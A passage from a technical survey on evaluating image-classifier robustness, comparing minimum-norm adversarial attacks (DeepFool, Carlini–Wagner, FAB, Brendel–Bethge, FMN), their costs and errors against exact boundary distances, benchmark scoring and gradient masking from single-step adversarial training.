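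This is the shortest move to the boundary of the linear classifier that matches the network at x_t. In L∞, every value moves by m/‖∇m‖₁ in the direction that reduces the margin. The two-class version of DeepFool is a form of Newton's method for finding a zero of a function (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). The iterates often land on the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02.

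With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the distance to the linearised boundary of each other class and moves to the nearest one. This avoids the blended direction that FGSM took in the earlier example with three linear scores. FGSM's single step gave a distance of 1.41 there, while DeepFool finds the true distance of 1 before its 2% extension.

Each iteration takes one forward pass and one gradient for each class considered. Implementations can limit the number of classes, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed attacks on one CIFAR-10 network using a 2015 laptop. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, FGSM took 0.18 seconds, and an older optimisation attack took more than 50 seconds.

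DeepFool saves time by stopping at the first label change, but this is also its main weakness. In the curved example, it jumps from the origin straight to (1, 0) and returns a distance of 1.02 after the extension. A small random start hardly helps. From (0, 0.01), the first step lands at (0.998, 0.050), which is already across the boundary and 0.999 from the origin. DeepFool stops there without using the gradient at that point, which would have led toward a nearer one.

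Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) found in *SuperDeepFool* that DeepFool's perturbations on CIFAR-10 were too long and pointed in the wrong direction. When they shortened the perturbations in small stages, the success rate fell sharply only at about 90% of the original length. The smallest L2 perturbation that reaches a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point should be 1. For DeepFool on one large network, the cosine was 0.21.

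A line search back towards the input corrects the length, and it reduced DeepFool's distance on that network from 0.19 to 0.16. To correct the direction, SuperDeepFool adds a projection. It first runs DeepFool to a boundary-crossing point x̃, computes the gradient w of the margin there and replaces the current point with

x + ((x̃ − x) · w / ‖w‖₂²) · w

The new perturbation is the part of the old one along w. If the new point is back in the original class, the attack runs DeepFool again from there; otherwise it stops. The cosine rose to 0.80. Projecting three times after a single DeepFool step worked worse than projecting once after DeepFool had crossed the boundary, perhaps because the repeated projections undo some of DeepFool's progress.

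Across the networks in the L2 tests, the attack used between 25 and 67 gradients per input, compared with 14 to 43 for DeepFool. Both attacks stop when they succeed, so the number of gradients depends on the input and an evaluator cannot set it in advance.

The smallest perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, but a perturbation that does so isn't necessarily the smallest. In the curved example, the perturbation from the origin to (1, 0) also meets the boundary at a right angle, so SuperDeepFool started at the origin makes no correction and returns a distance of about 1.00.

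### Penalising distance: the Carlini–Wagner attack

The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) replaces the search for a crossing with a single quantity to minimise. Its usual L2 form, for an attack that accepts any other label, is

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, m(x + δ))

The first term penalises large perturbations, and the second penalises a point for staying in the original class. Once the label changes, the second term is zero and the attack continues by reducing only the distance. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes it as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimises w, which can take any value. It uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step length to each coordinate. Each update takes two passes.

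The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label relative to keeping the perturbation small. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the attack, it rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. The best value differs between inputs, so an outer loop searches for it. In the pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the attack runs the whole optimisation for one c, adjusts c according to the result and repeats, keeping the smallest successful perturbation.

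In the curved example, the margin is 1 − x₁ − 2x₂². Differentiating the objective shows that x₂ shrinks towards zero when c is below 0.5 and grows when c is above it. A run that starts slightly off the axis therefore fails for c below 0.5, but for c a little above 0.5 it can settle at one of the two nearest boundary points, (0.25, ±0.612). A run that starts exactly at the origin again stays on the axis and stops at x₁ = c/2, so it cannot reach the boundary until c is 2, and then it reports a distance of 1.00.

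Published C&W settings allow very different amounts of computation. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) used nine values of c with up to 100 iterations each on CIFAR-10, which is at most 1,800 passes per image. Croce and Hein allowed 40 values with up to 10,000 iterations each, or at most 800,000 passes. Most of their C&W runs must have ended far short of that limit, because in their runtime comparison C&W took 3,691 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while a different attack that made about 30,000 passes per image took 12,093 seconds.

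Running an attack for fewer iterations can distort a comparison between networks. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) tested networks whose weights and activations take only two values. Training on adversarial examples seemed to help such a network considerably when the C&W attack ran for 10 to 100 iterations, but at 1,000 iterations, the number Carlini and Wagner recommend, the benefit was indistinguishable from random error.

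The L∞ version needs even more computation because it has a second setting, a threshold above which it penalises individual pixel changes. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) searched eight values of c and 30 thresholds for each MNIST digit, with up to 2,000 iterations for every combination. That allows 480,000 iterations, or almost a million passes, for one digit. The experiment used only 100 test images because the attack required so much computation.

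### Staying near the boundary: FAB and Brendel–Bethge

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein introduced, starts from the same linear approximation as DeepFool but keeps pulling the search back towards the input. At each iteration it finds the nearest linearised boundary and computes two shortest moves to it within the pixel limits: δ_t from the current point x_t, and δ₀ from the original input x. It then mixes the two results:

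x_{t+1} = (1 − a) · (x_t + ηδ_t) + a · (x + ηδ₀)

The factor η is slightly above 1 (1.05 on MNIST and CIFAR-10) and helps the attack cross the boundary. The weight a is small when the current point is close to the boundary, where the approximation is good, and never exceeds 0.1 in those experiments. When the label changes, FAB records the distance, moves 10% of the way back to the input and continues. After the last iteration, FAB does a short search along the line to the input to reduce the size of the best perturbation found.

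Each FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass. With the usual 100 iterations and three more forward passes for the final search, a run takes 303 passes. Because FAB returns a distance, one run gives the whole robustness curve, while PGD has to be run separately for each perturbation size. FAB also has no step length to tune, and its result does not change if all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant.

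The first FAB run starts at the input, so in the curved example it stays on the axis and returns a distance of 1.00. A restart begins at a random point at half the best distance so far, here on a circle of radius 0.5. From (0.354, 0.354), the first iteration crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.740 and the second at 0.692. Later iterations approach 0.66. More iterations of the first run would have left the estimate at 1.00, but the restart lowers it by a third.

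The Brendel–Bethge attack, from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, works in the opposite direction. It starts at a point that already has a different label, usually the nearest image in the dataset that the network assigns to another class. Up to ten bisection steps between that image and the input find a point on the boundary, and the attack then follows the boundary towards the input. At the current point x_t, it chooses the step s that solves

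minimise ‖x_t + s − x‖ subject to ∇m(x_t) · s = −m(x_t) and ‖s‖₂² ≤ r

together with the pixel limits. The first condition keeps the new point on the linearised boundary. The second keeps the step short enough for the linear approximation to hold.

In the curved example, suppose the starting point is (1, 1). Bisection leads to (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.707 from the input. If r is large enough not to interfere, the first step goes to (0.3, 0.6), at 0.671, and the second to about (0.254, 0.611), at 0.662. Two gradients bring the attack within 0.1% of the true distance. If the starting point is (2, 0), bisection leads to (1, 0), where the boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. No step along the linearised boundary brings the point closer to the input, so the attack returns a distance of 1.00.

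The attack starts from an image that the model already labels differently, so it always yields a valid distance and the average has no missing values. Gradients also tend to be more reliable near the boundary than near the input. In L2, the attack generally came close to convergence after 10 to 20 queries (forward passes), whereas C&W often needed several hundred. The drawbacks are that the attack needs a starting image, depends on which one is used, and has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

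### Adjusting the size limit: Fast Minimum-Norm

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) turns PGD into a minimum-norm attack by changing the perturbation limit ε during the run. Each iteration updates ε and then the perturbation. Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended this idea to other norms from an earlier L2 attack, Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN).

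Until the label changes for the first time, FMN sets the limit from a linear estimate of the distance still to go:

ε = ‖δ‖ + m(x + δ) / ‖∇m(x + δ)‖_q

where the q-norm is again the dual norm. After that, it multiplies ε by 1 − γ whenever the current point has a different label and by 1 + γ whenever it does not. The fraction γ starts at 0.05 or 0.3 and shrinks to 0.0001, so the limit swings around the boundary and gradually settles. The perturbation then takes a step that reduces the margin, and the attack projects it back to the limit:

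δ ← Π_ε( δ − α · ∇m / ‖∇m‖₂ )

Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass. Pintor and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations per input and counted the queries each attack needed to come within 10% of its own final distance. On three defended CIFAR-10 networks, FMN needed 7 to 28 queries in L2 and 14 to 22 in L∞. On four MNIST networks, it needed 16 to 190 in L2. An attack that settles quickly at a poor distance scores well on this measure, so the measure is more useful for choosing an iteration count than for ranking attacks.

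If FMN starts at the origin of the curved example, it also stays on the x₁ axis and settles at 1.00. A small random start makes x₂ nonzero. The perturbation then moves further around the circle each time the limit shrinks, as in PGD, and can reach 0.661 in a single run, unlike PGD with bisection. FMN can also start from an image with another label, after ten bisection steps like those in Brendel–Bethge. Pintor and colleagues ran it from both kinds of starting point and kept the better result. They suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the input explain why FMN did slightly worse than its rivals on a few robust models.

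### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent work combines these methods and adapts them to new kinds of data. *MiniFool* (2025) attacks classifiers of physics measurements, where each feature has its own uncertainty. Like C&W, it minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the gap between the network's output and a target score. It measures each change relative to the feature's uncertainty, and an attack parameter scales all the uncertainties. The evaluator can trace how the score changes as this parameter grows. The minimisation takes more computation than many other attacks, and the resulting perturbation sizes are not comparable with ordinary L2 distances.

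Scionis and colleagues combine several minimum-norm attacks in an ensemble. They also distinguish untargeted runs, which accept any new label, from targeted runs, which steer the search towards a chosen class. A targeted run that ends in a different wrong class still gives a valid distance, so the chosen class is only a guide. In the curved example, a second route could help for the same reason as a second starting point, but every run adds computation.

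### Comparing the costs

Some passes take longer than others. On the CIFAR-10 networks, Pintor and colleagues measured 25 to 30 milliseconds per query for FMN in L2 and 84 to 109 for FAB, which computes gradients for all classes. Croce and Hein's runtimes fit this pattern. With 100 starts on CIFAR-10, PGD at five sizes made about five times as many passes as FAB but took only 2.6 times as long. For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein also offer a targeted version of FAB that needs the gradient for only one pair of classes at a time.

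A count of gradients may not show large differences in running time. On one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues timed SuperDeepFool at 0.48 seconds, FMN at 1.42, FAB at 2.33 and C&W at 734.8. SuperDeepFool used a quarter as many gradients as FMN but took about a third of the time.

The counts below are for one starting point and the stated settings. The DeepFool and SuperDeepFool figures are averages measured in L2.

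| Attack | Norm | Passes per input | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step with bisection | L2, L∞ | 13 | Wrong direction where the boundary curves |
| PGD at one size, 100 steps | L2, L∞ | 201 | Gives no distance; step length needs tuning |
| PGD with ten halvings | L2, L∞ | 2,211 | One failed run rules out all smaller sizes |
| Small steps to the first label change | L2, L∞ | 2 per step | Overshoots by up to one step; may cross far from the nearest point |
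| DeepFool | L2, L∞ | 14–43 backward, plus forward passes | Stops as soon as the label changes |
| SuperDeepFool | Mainly L2 | 25–67 backward, plus forward passes | Can stop at a boundary point that is not the nearest |
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 values of c, 250 iterations each | Mainly L2 | 4,500 | Needs a separate search for c on each input |
| FAB, 100 iterations | L1, L2, L∞ | 303 | Slow passes when there are many classes |
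| Brendel–Bethge, 100 iterations | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | Up to 210 | Needs a starting point with another label, and depends on it |
| FMN, 100 iterations | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | 200 | Noisy or flat gradients near the input |

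## Measured gaps between cheap attacks, strong attacks and exact distances

Measuring attack bias requires exact boundary distances, and researchers can compute those only for small networks. On such networks, a single-step attack overestimates the mean distance by 30% to 45%, the best iterative attack by 6% to 11%, and a pool of seven attacks by 2% to 5%. On networks of practical size, an evaluator can only compare attacks with one another, which can reveal a weak attack but not how much the strongest one overestimates the distance.

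### How researchers obtain exact distances

An exact method has to find a perturbation that changes the label and prove that no smaller one does. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a program called Reluplex for this. Given a ReLU network, an input and a size δ, Reluplex either proves that no perturbation up to δ changes the label or returns one that does. Bisection over δ then finds the distance to within 0.001.

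Proving an exact distance takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used an MNIST network with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. For each of ten images, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits, which makes 90 cases. In the L∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 cases before the time limit. It finished 81 on a second copy of the network, trained on PGD attacks, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

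In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) built UG100, a much larger collection of exact L∞ distances for 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. For each dataset, they trained three small architectures in three ways: ordinary training, training on PGD attacks, and PGD training with an extra loss term and pruning. The eighteen networks have one or two hidden layers and between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. The distances were computed with MIPVerify, a solver that represents each unit's on-off state as a binary variable, and took about 45,000 core-hours.

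Both sets of results cover only small networks, and the CIFAR-10 networks in UG100 are poor classifiers, labelling only 48% to 56% of images correctly after ordinary training. Marro and Lombardi also left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases for which the solver failed to prove the minimum distance. For one CIFAR-10 network, this excluded 44% of the images. The attack error on the excluded images is unknown, and it could be larger than average if the features that slow the solver down also make the attacks less accurate.

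### Single attacks against the truth

Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks, including a search with uniform random noise, at a "strong" setting and a "balanced" one that used less computation. The table gives the percentage by which each attack's mean distance exceeded the mean exact distance, averaged over the nine networks for each dataset. The basic iterative method is an early relative of PGD that starts from the input itself.

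| Attack | MNIST, strong | MNIST, balanced | CIFAR-10, strong | CIFAR-10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a search over ε | 44.4% | 44.4% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 21.6% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 11.7% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| PGD with a search over ε | 11.0% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 22.6% | 10.7% | 17.4% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 18.7% | 508.7% | 50.6% |
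| Uniform noise | 414% | 522% | 1,207% | 1,618% |
| Smallest distance from all seven | 4.1% | 4.7% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

FGSM includes a search over the step length here, so almost all of its error comes from moving in the wrong direction. The error varies between networks, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. The exact distances on CIFAR-10 are tiny, so the absolute error there is often small. 69% of the FGSM distances were within 1/255 of the exact distance, compared with 28% on MNIST.

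DeepFool came closest to the exact distances on CIFAR-10, with a fraction of PGD's computation, but on MNIST in the strong setting its error was about twice PGD's. It probably did well on CIFAR-10 because a network with one or two hidden layers is almost linear over the short distances involved there. DeepFool is almost exact on such a network, while FGSM and PGD usually still move in a blend of directions towards several classes.

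A sensible step length helped more than extra computation. The strong setting gave most of the iterative attacks between 1,000 and 5,000 iterations, compared with 100 or 200 in the balanced setting. Yet the Brendel–Bethge attack's error on CIFAR-10 was ten times as large in the strong setting as in the balanced one. Its steps started a hundred times shorter in the strong setting and shrank during the run, so the attack probably stalled long before it came near the input. The basic iterative method had a similar problem. With 5,000 steps of 0.00001, it could change a pixel value by at most 0.05, and it found no label change for 8% of the images.

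The balanced setting also required a lot of computation, although it was lighter by comparison. PGD could try up to 50 values of ε with 200 iterations each, which allows 20,000 passes per image. Marro and Lombardi also tested smaller limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 model calls, and found that DeepFool gave adequate distances within very few calls.

The Carlini–Wagner attack did somewhat better in the 2017 experiment. In the L∞ cases that Reluplex finished, the attack's distances were on average within 11.6% of the minimum, on both the ordinary network and the PGD-trained one. Each of these is the distance to a chosen class, and the boundary distance is the smallest of the nine class distances. The attack's relative error on the boundary distance is at most its error for the nearest class, because attacking the other classes as well can only lower the result.

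An average of 12% conceals some large misses. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. Carlini and colleagues traced these misses to gradient descent that first led away from the nearest label change and then settled in a worse local minimum. If they moved the starting point slightly towards the known minimum, the attack found it. Random moves did not help much, which is unsurprising with 784 pixels, since a random direction rarely points towards one particular part of the boundary. (In the two-dimensional example of the earlier sections, almost any nudge was enough.)

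When the attack did badly for one target class, it also often did badly for the others on the same image. For one image of a 9, the exact distances were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found. Trying more target classes therefore may not help when the attack does badly on an image.

### What a pool of attacks adds

In the strong setting, keeping the smallest distance from all seven attacks reduced the average overestimate to 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. With the balanced pool, which takes less computation, the average overestimate was about half a percentage point higher on MNIST, at 4.65%, and no higher on CIFAR-10, at 2.04%. The balanced pool ran in about eight hours on one desktop computer with a graphics card.

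The pool does much better than its members because the attacks fail on different images. On MNIST, the distances found by PGD alone were 11% too high in the strong setting. Adding Carlini–Wagner reduced this error to 8.0%, and then adding Brendel–Bethge reduced it to 4.7%. The other four attacks together removed only another 0.6 points. The distances found by Brendel–Bethge alone were 18.5% too high, yet removing it from the full pool raised the error more than removing any other attack, from 4.1% to 6.8%. Brendel–Bethge starts from the far side of the boundary, so it reaches parts of the boundary that the other attacks miss.

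FGSM and uniform noise contributed nothing measurable. Once a pool contains good iterative attacks, an evaluator can drop both without changing the estimate.

### Predictable errors and comparisons between models

Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack that always returned a distance 10% too large would be as good as an exact one for many purposes, because dividing by 1.1 would recover the exact distance. To test how consistent the overestimates are, they fitted a straight line between the exact distances and the pool's distances on each network. The average R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10 for the strong pool, and 0.990 and 0.998 for the balanced pool. For FGSM alone it was 0.76 and 0.85, so a correction would leave much larger errors on individual images.

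They also fitted lines designed to lie below the exact distance for 99% of images, which would turn an attack distance into an estimate that seldom overstates robustness. On images not used in the fit, between 0.9% and 1.3% of exact distances fell below the line in 35 of 36 tests, and 4.1% did in the other.

However, fitting such a line requires exact distances for the network under test. A line fitted to another network is accurate only to the extent that attack errors on the two networks are similar, and the strong pool's overestimate ranged from 0.3% to 8.8% across the eighteen networks. For all six architectures, this overestimate was larger after PGD training than after ordinary training. In the most extreme case, it rose from 4.5% to 8.8%, which would exaggerate the benefit of PGD training by about 4%.

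An error that two models share largely cancels when an evaluator compares them. Reluplex finished the same 35 L∞ cases on both the ordinary and the PGD-trained MNIST network. The mean distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 0.042 on the ordinary network to 0.18 on the PGD-trained one, a factor of 4.3. The exact mean rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The exact distances also confirmed that the improvement was uneven, since the PGD-trained network was less robust in 7 of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average.

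Attack bias cannot reverse the order of two models if the measured lead is larger than the attack's largest relative error. Suppose model A's mean attack distance is c times model B's, and the attack overestimates A by at most a fraction b. Since the attack cannot underestimate B, A's true mean is at least c/(1 + b) times B's. The largest error of the balanced pool on any of the eighteen networks was 9.5%, so a 10% lead would have settled the order there, ignoring sampling error. With FGSM on MNIST, a 44% lead would not have been enough, because 44% was the average error and some networks exceeded it.

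### Early-stopped PGD on a larger network

Siedel and colleagues compared attacks on a more realistic CIFAR-10 network, the 28-layer WideResNet-28-4. Exact distances are not available for a network of this size. They used a standard version, a "robust" version trained with random noise and other random changes to the images, and an adversarially trained network of similar design.

The baseline ran PGD in small steps until the label first changed, so its accuracy depends largely on the step length. In tests on 50 images, long steps made the distances cluster at a few values. On 20 images, shorter steps reduced the mean distance but increased the running time.

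One 8-bit colour level, 1/255 or about 0.0039, is a natural step size but too coarse for the standard network, whose mean L∞ distance is only 0.0052. If the label changes at 0.0052, an attack with this step size passes 0.0039, stops at 0.0078 and overestimates the distance by 50%. With the step size of 0.0003 that Siedel and colleagues chose, it stops at 0.0054, an overestimate of 4%. This increases the number of steps from two to 18, which still takes little computation.

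They then compared this attack with six others on 20 images and the standard network:

- In L∞, it gave the smallest distances on average. HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted labels and no gradients, found smaller ones for some images but took longer per step.
- In L2, Carlini–Wagner was usually the closest. The early-stopped PGD remained competitive and won on some images, and Carlini–Wagner took about 40 times as long.
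- In L1, the elastic-net attack, a variant of Carlini–Wagner that also penalises the L1 size, was clearly better on almost every image.

Twenty images is a small sample, but every attack ran on the same ones, so differences between images affect the comparison less than they would affect an estimate of the mean. The L2 result is the most useful for planning an evaluation. A forty-fold increase in running time reduced the distance only modestly, and the faster attack still found the smaller perturbation for some inputs.

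For their final estimates, Siedel and colleagues ran the baseline and the best second attack for each norm on 500 images.

| Network | Mean L1 distance | Mean L2 distance | Mean L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.66 | 0.146 | 0.0052 |
| Trained with random alterations | 7.67 | 0.305 | 0.0102 |
| Adversarially trained | – | 1.78 | – |

Random alterations roughly doubled the distance to the boundary in every norm. In L2, the adversarially trained network was twelve times as far from its boundary as the standard one. By the bound above, an attack would have to overestimate the distance for the network with random alterations by about 100% before the standard network could be the more robust of the two. Robust accuracy at the usual L∞ size of 8/255 hardly differs between these two networks, at 0% for one and 1.4% for the other.

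### AttackBench: equal budgets and a common score

Attacks are hard to compare across papers because each paper allows a different amount of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, drawn from six software libraries and from the original authors' code. The tests covered nine networks, from undefended to strongly defended, and used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images.

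A wrapper around each network counts the passes. Once an attack has used its allotted passes, the wrapper returns zero gradients and the correct label, so the attack can make no further progress. The wrapper also stores the smallest successful perturbation from the run, in case the attack returns a worse one. For fixed-budget attacks, AttackBench spreads the passes over ten values of ε. It doubles or halves ε until it has bracketed the label change, then bisects.

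The score, called optimality, compares each attack with the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. Let b be the mean of those smallest distances over the correctly classified images, ε₀ the largest of them, and a the attack's own mean with every distance capped at ε₀. By the area identity from the first section, the definition comes down to

score = (ε₀ − a) / (ε₀ − b)

An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%. Rearranging gives the overestimate relative to the best known distances:

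(a − b) / b = (1 − score) · (ε₀/b − 1)

The same score can therefore correspond to very different errors. If the most distant image is three times as far from the boundary as the average one, a score of 98% means an overestimate of 4%, and a score of 90% means 20%. If it is six times as far, the overestimates are 10% and 50%. The true overestimate is larger because b is also an attack result.

The next table shows L2 scores for the best implementation of each attack on two CIFAR-10 networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step length, and its targeted form tries several classes and keeps the best result. Decoupling Direction and Norm is the predecessor of FMN.

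| Attack | Passes used, undefended network | Score, undefended | Score, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a search over ε | 60 | 45.5% | 36.0% |
| DeepFool | 161 | 67.2% | 50.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1,998 | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| FAB | 1,981 | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| FMN | 2,000 | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Decoupling Direction and Norm | 2,000 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 1,115 | 98.9% | 97.5% |

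The five strong attacks score within three points of each other, so the choice among them matters little on these two networks. DeepFool and FGSM score much lower. Assuming the most distant image is three times as far away as the average, FGSM's score on the undefended network corresponds to an overestimate of about 109%, and DeepFool's to about 66%.

DeepFool was the best single attack on the small CIFAR-10 networks in UG100, with an error of 6%. The norms differ, but AttackBench also ranks DeepFool among the five worst attacks in L∞, with an average score of 47% on CIFAR-10. The results for networks with one or two hidden layers therefore don't apply to deep networks, at least for attacks that stop at the first label change. The 32% and 44% measured for FGSM may be too optimistic for the same reason.

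FGSM also scored lower on the adversarially trained network than on the undefended one, even though adversarial training makes a network closer to linear around the data. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because ε₀/b differs between the networks. A robust network's boundary is also further away, often beyond the perturbation sizes used in training, where the initial gradient is a less reliable guide to the boundary.

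Across all five CIFAR-10 networks, Decoupling Direction and Norm and Auto-PGD tied for the lead in L2, with an average of 93%. In L∞, the two forms of Auto-PGD led with nearly 98%. Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack, so bisection over ε can be as effective as an attack designed to find the minimum norm, despite the risk that one failed run rules out all smaller sizes. Nearly all of the top attacks normalise the gradient, so that its length doesn't affect the step, and none of the winners uses a fixed step length. No attack reached an average of 100%, which agrees with the UG100 finding that a pool of attacks does better than its best member.

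### The same attack in different software

Some of the largest gaps in these comparisons are between two implementations of the same attack. On the adversarially trained network in the table above, one library's version of PGD scored 94.9% in L2 and another's scored 29.4%, with almost the same number of passes.

Cinà and colleagues traced several such gaps to default settings. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox runs Auto-PGD with five random starts, while the original code uses one. Under a fixed budget, the extra starts use up the passes before the search reaches small values of ε, and the average L1 score on CIFAR-10 falls from 91% to 26%. On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36% in L2 and 39% in L∞, while a reimplementation with a different loss function scored 96% and 97%.

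Some attack implementations don't work as intended. The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes if the starting procedure leaves any image with its original label. On the undefended network, the Foolbox version averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes per image, so it never began to follow the boundary. The Foolbox version's place near the bottom of the AttackBench ranking is therefore no evidence against the method, which was the most valuable member of the UG100 pool on MNIST.

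The scores of such failed runs are suspect. One library's Auto-PGD made a single forward pass per image on the undefended network and was counted as successful on 5.2% of images, which must be those the network already misclassified. Its score should be zero by the definition, but the published L2 score is 66%. It is safer to compare scores among implementations that changed the label on nearly every image. Those in the table did so on at least 92% of images.

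Siedel and colleagues had similar problems with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, from which they took all their attacks. Its PGD variants did not stop when the label changed but used the whole perturbation limit, so they were useless for measuring distance until the one-step loop replaced their own. The toolbox's DeepFool and its iterative FGSM, which is meant to estimate distance, also returned needlessly large perturbations. Software may also explain part of Carlini–Wagner's forty-fold running time, because AttackBench found that some implementations compute two gradients separately when one backward pass would be enough.

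Attack programs commonly return the last perturbation instead of the best. The AttackBench wrapper hides this fault by keeping the best one, so an evaluator who runs the same program without a wrapper could get larger distances than those in the benchmark.

### From distance errors to robust accuracy

If an attack overestimates every boundary distance by the same factor k, the measured robust accuracy at ε is the true robust accuracy at ε/k. This stretches the robustness curve horizontally, so the error at a given ε is large where the curve falls quickly and small where it is flat.

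The CIFAR-10 network that Risse and colleagues trained on attacked inputs had a robust accuracy of 32% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255. If those figures were exact and an attack overestimated every distance by 32%, FGSM's average error on the small CIFAR-10 networks, the estimate at 8/255 would equal the true robust accuracy at about 6.1/255. Linear interpolation between the two points puts that at about 20%, more than double the true 8%.

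The gap can also be modest. For a PGD-trained ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, Robey's 2025 thesis reports robust accuracy of 53.7% under FGSM and 48.1% under 20-step PGD. PGD therefore found a label change that FGSM missed on at least 5.6% of the inputs. The true robust accuracy is at most 48.1%, and a stronger attack could give a lower estimate.

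## When a weak attack makes a fragile model look robust

Most of the attack errors so far have been moderate, but on some models they are extreme. An attack can give an estimated robust accuracy above 80% at a perturbation size where the true robust accuracy is close to zero. This happens when the gradient near the input is a poor predictor of the loss further away.

### True risk and the risk an attack reveals

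Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give this error a formal definition. The adversarial risk L of a model is its average loss when every input moves to the worst point within a set distance. Nobody can compute that worst point for a large network, so evaluators report L̂, the average loss at the points that one particular attack finds. The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

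obscurity = L − L̂

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, L is 1 minus the true robust accuracy and L̂ is 1 minus the measured robust accuracy. Obscurity is then the number of percentage points by which the attack overestimates robust accuracy. Calculating it exactly requires knowing L, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound. If one attack leaves accuracy at 75% and a stronger one leaves it at 10%, the model's obscurity to the weaker attack is at least 65 points.

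Measured robust accuracy can be high because few nearby perturbations change the predicted label, or because many do and the attack misses them. Ordinary test accuracy does not have this ambiguity, because an average over random test inputs is unbiased.

### Training on single-step attacks

Adversarial training attacks each training image and adjusts the network's weights so that it classifies the attacked version correctly. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if the attack takes a single step, training can reach a low loss in two ways. It can move the decision boundary away from the image in every direction, or it can bend the loss close to the image so that the gradient leads the attack to a version the network still classifies correctly.

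An example with one input value shows how little bending it takes. Let z be the change to that value, and suppose the label changes when

L(z) = z − 0.02 · sin(100z)

reaches 0.1. The sine term adds only a small ripple, and L first reaches 0.1 at z = 0.096, which is the boundary distance. But the slope at z = 0 is 1 − 2 = −1. The single step therefore moves z downwards, away from the boundary, and no step length changes the label. The slope is positive at two thirds of all positions, so a random move across the ripple before computing the gradient usually corrects the direction.

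Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of distortion in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that other researchers had trained on single-step attacks of L∞ size up to 16/256. The table gives error rates at that size.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on single-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then single step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
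| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Single step computed on a different network | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Measured with the plain single-step attack, training appears to prevent 43 points of error. Adding a random step before the gradient step shrinks the apparent benefit to 15 points, although the attack still computes only one gradient. On the trained network, adding the random step causes more errors than adding another gradient step. Perturbations computed on a different network also cause more errors than those computed on the trained network itself.

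The trained network's gradient was longer on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), but its direction had become uninformative. On 1,000 test images from the ordinary network, the single step reached 19% of the highest loss that an iterative attack found. On the trained network, it reached only 7%. The average cosine between the single-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

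A random start stops helping if the network was also trained with one. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their random-start attack and measured over 90% accuracy under that attack. Accuracy was 18.0% under 20-step PGD. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) calls this "pseudo robustness" and adds terms to the training loss to discourage it.

### Catastrophic overfitting

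Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that robust accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to 0% on the training data partway through single-step training, while the network still resists the attack it trains on. They named this catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against L∞ perturbations of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts.

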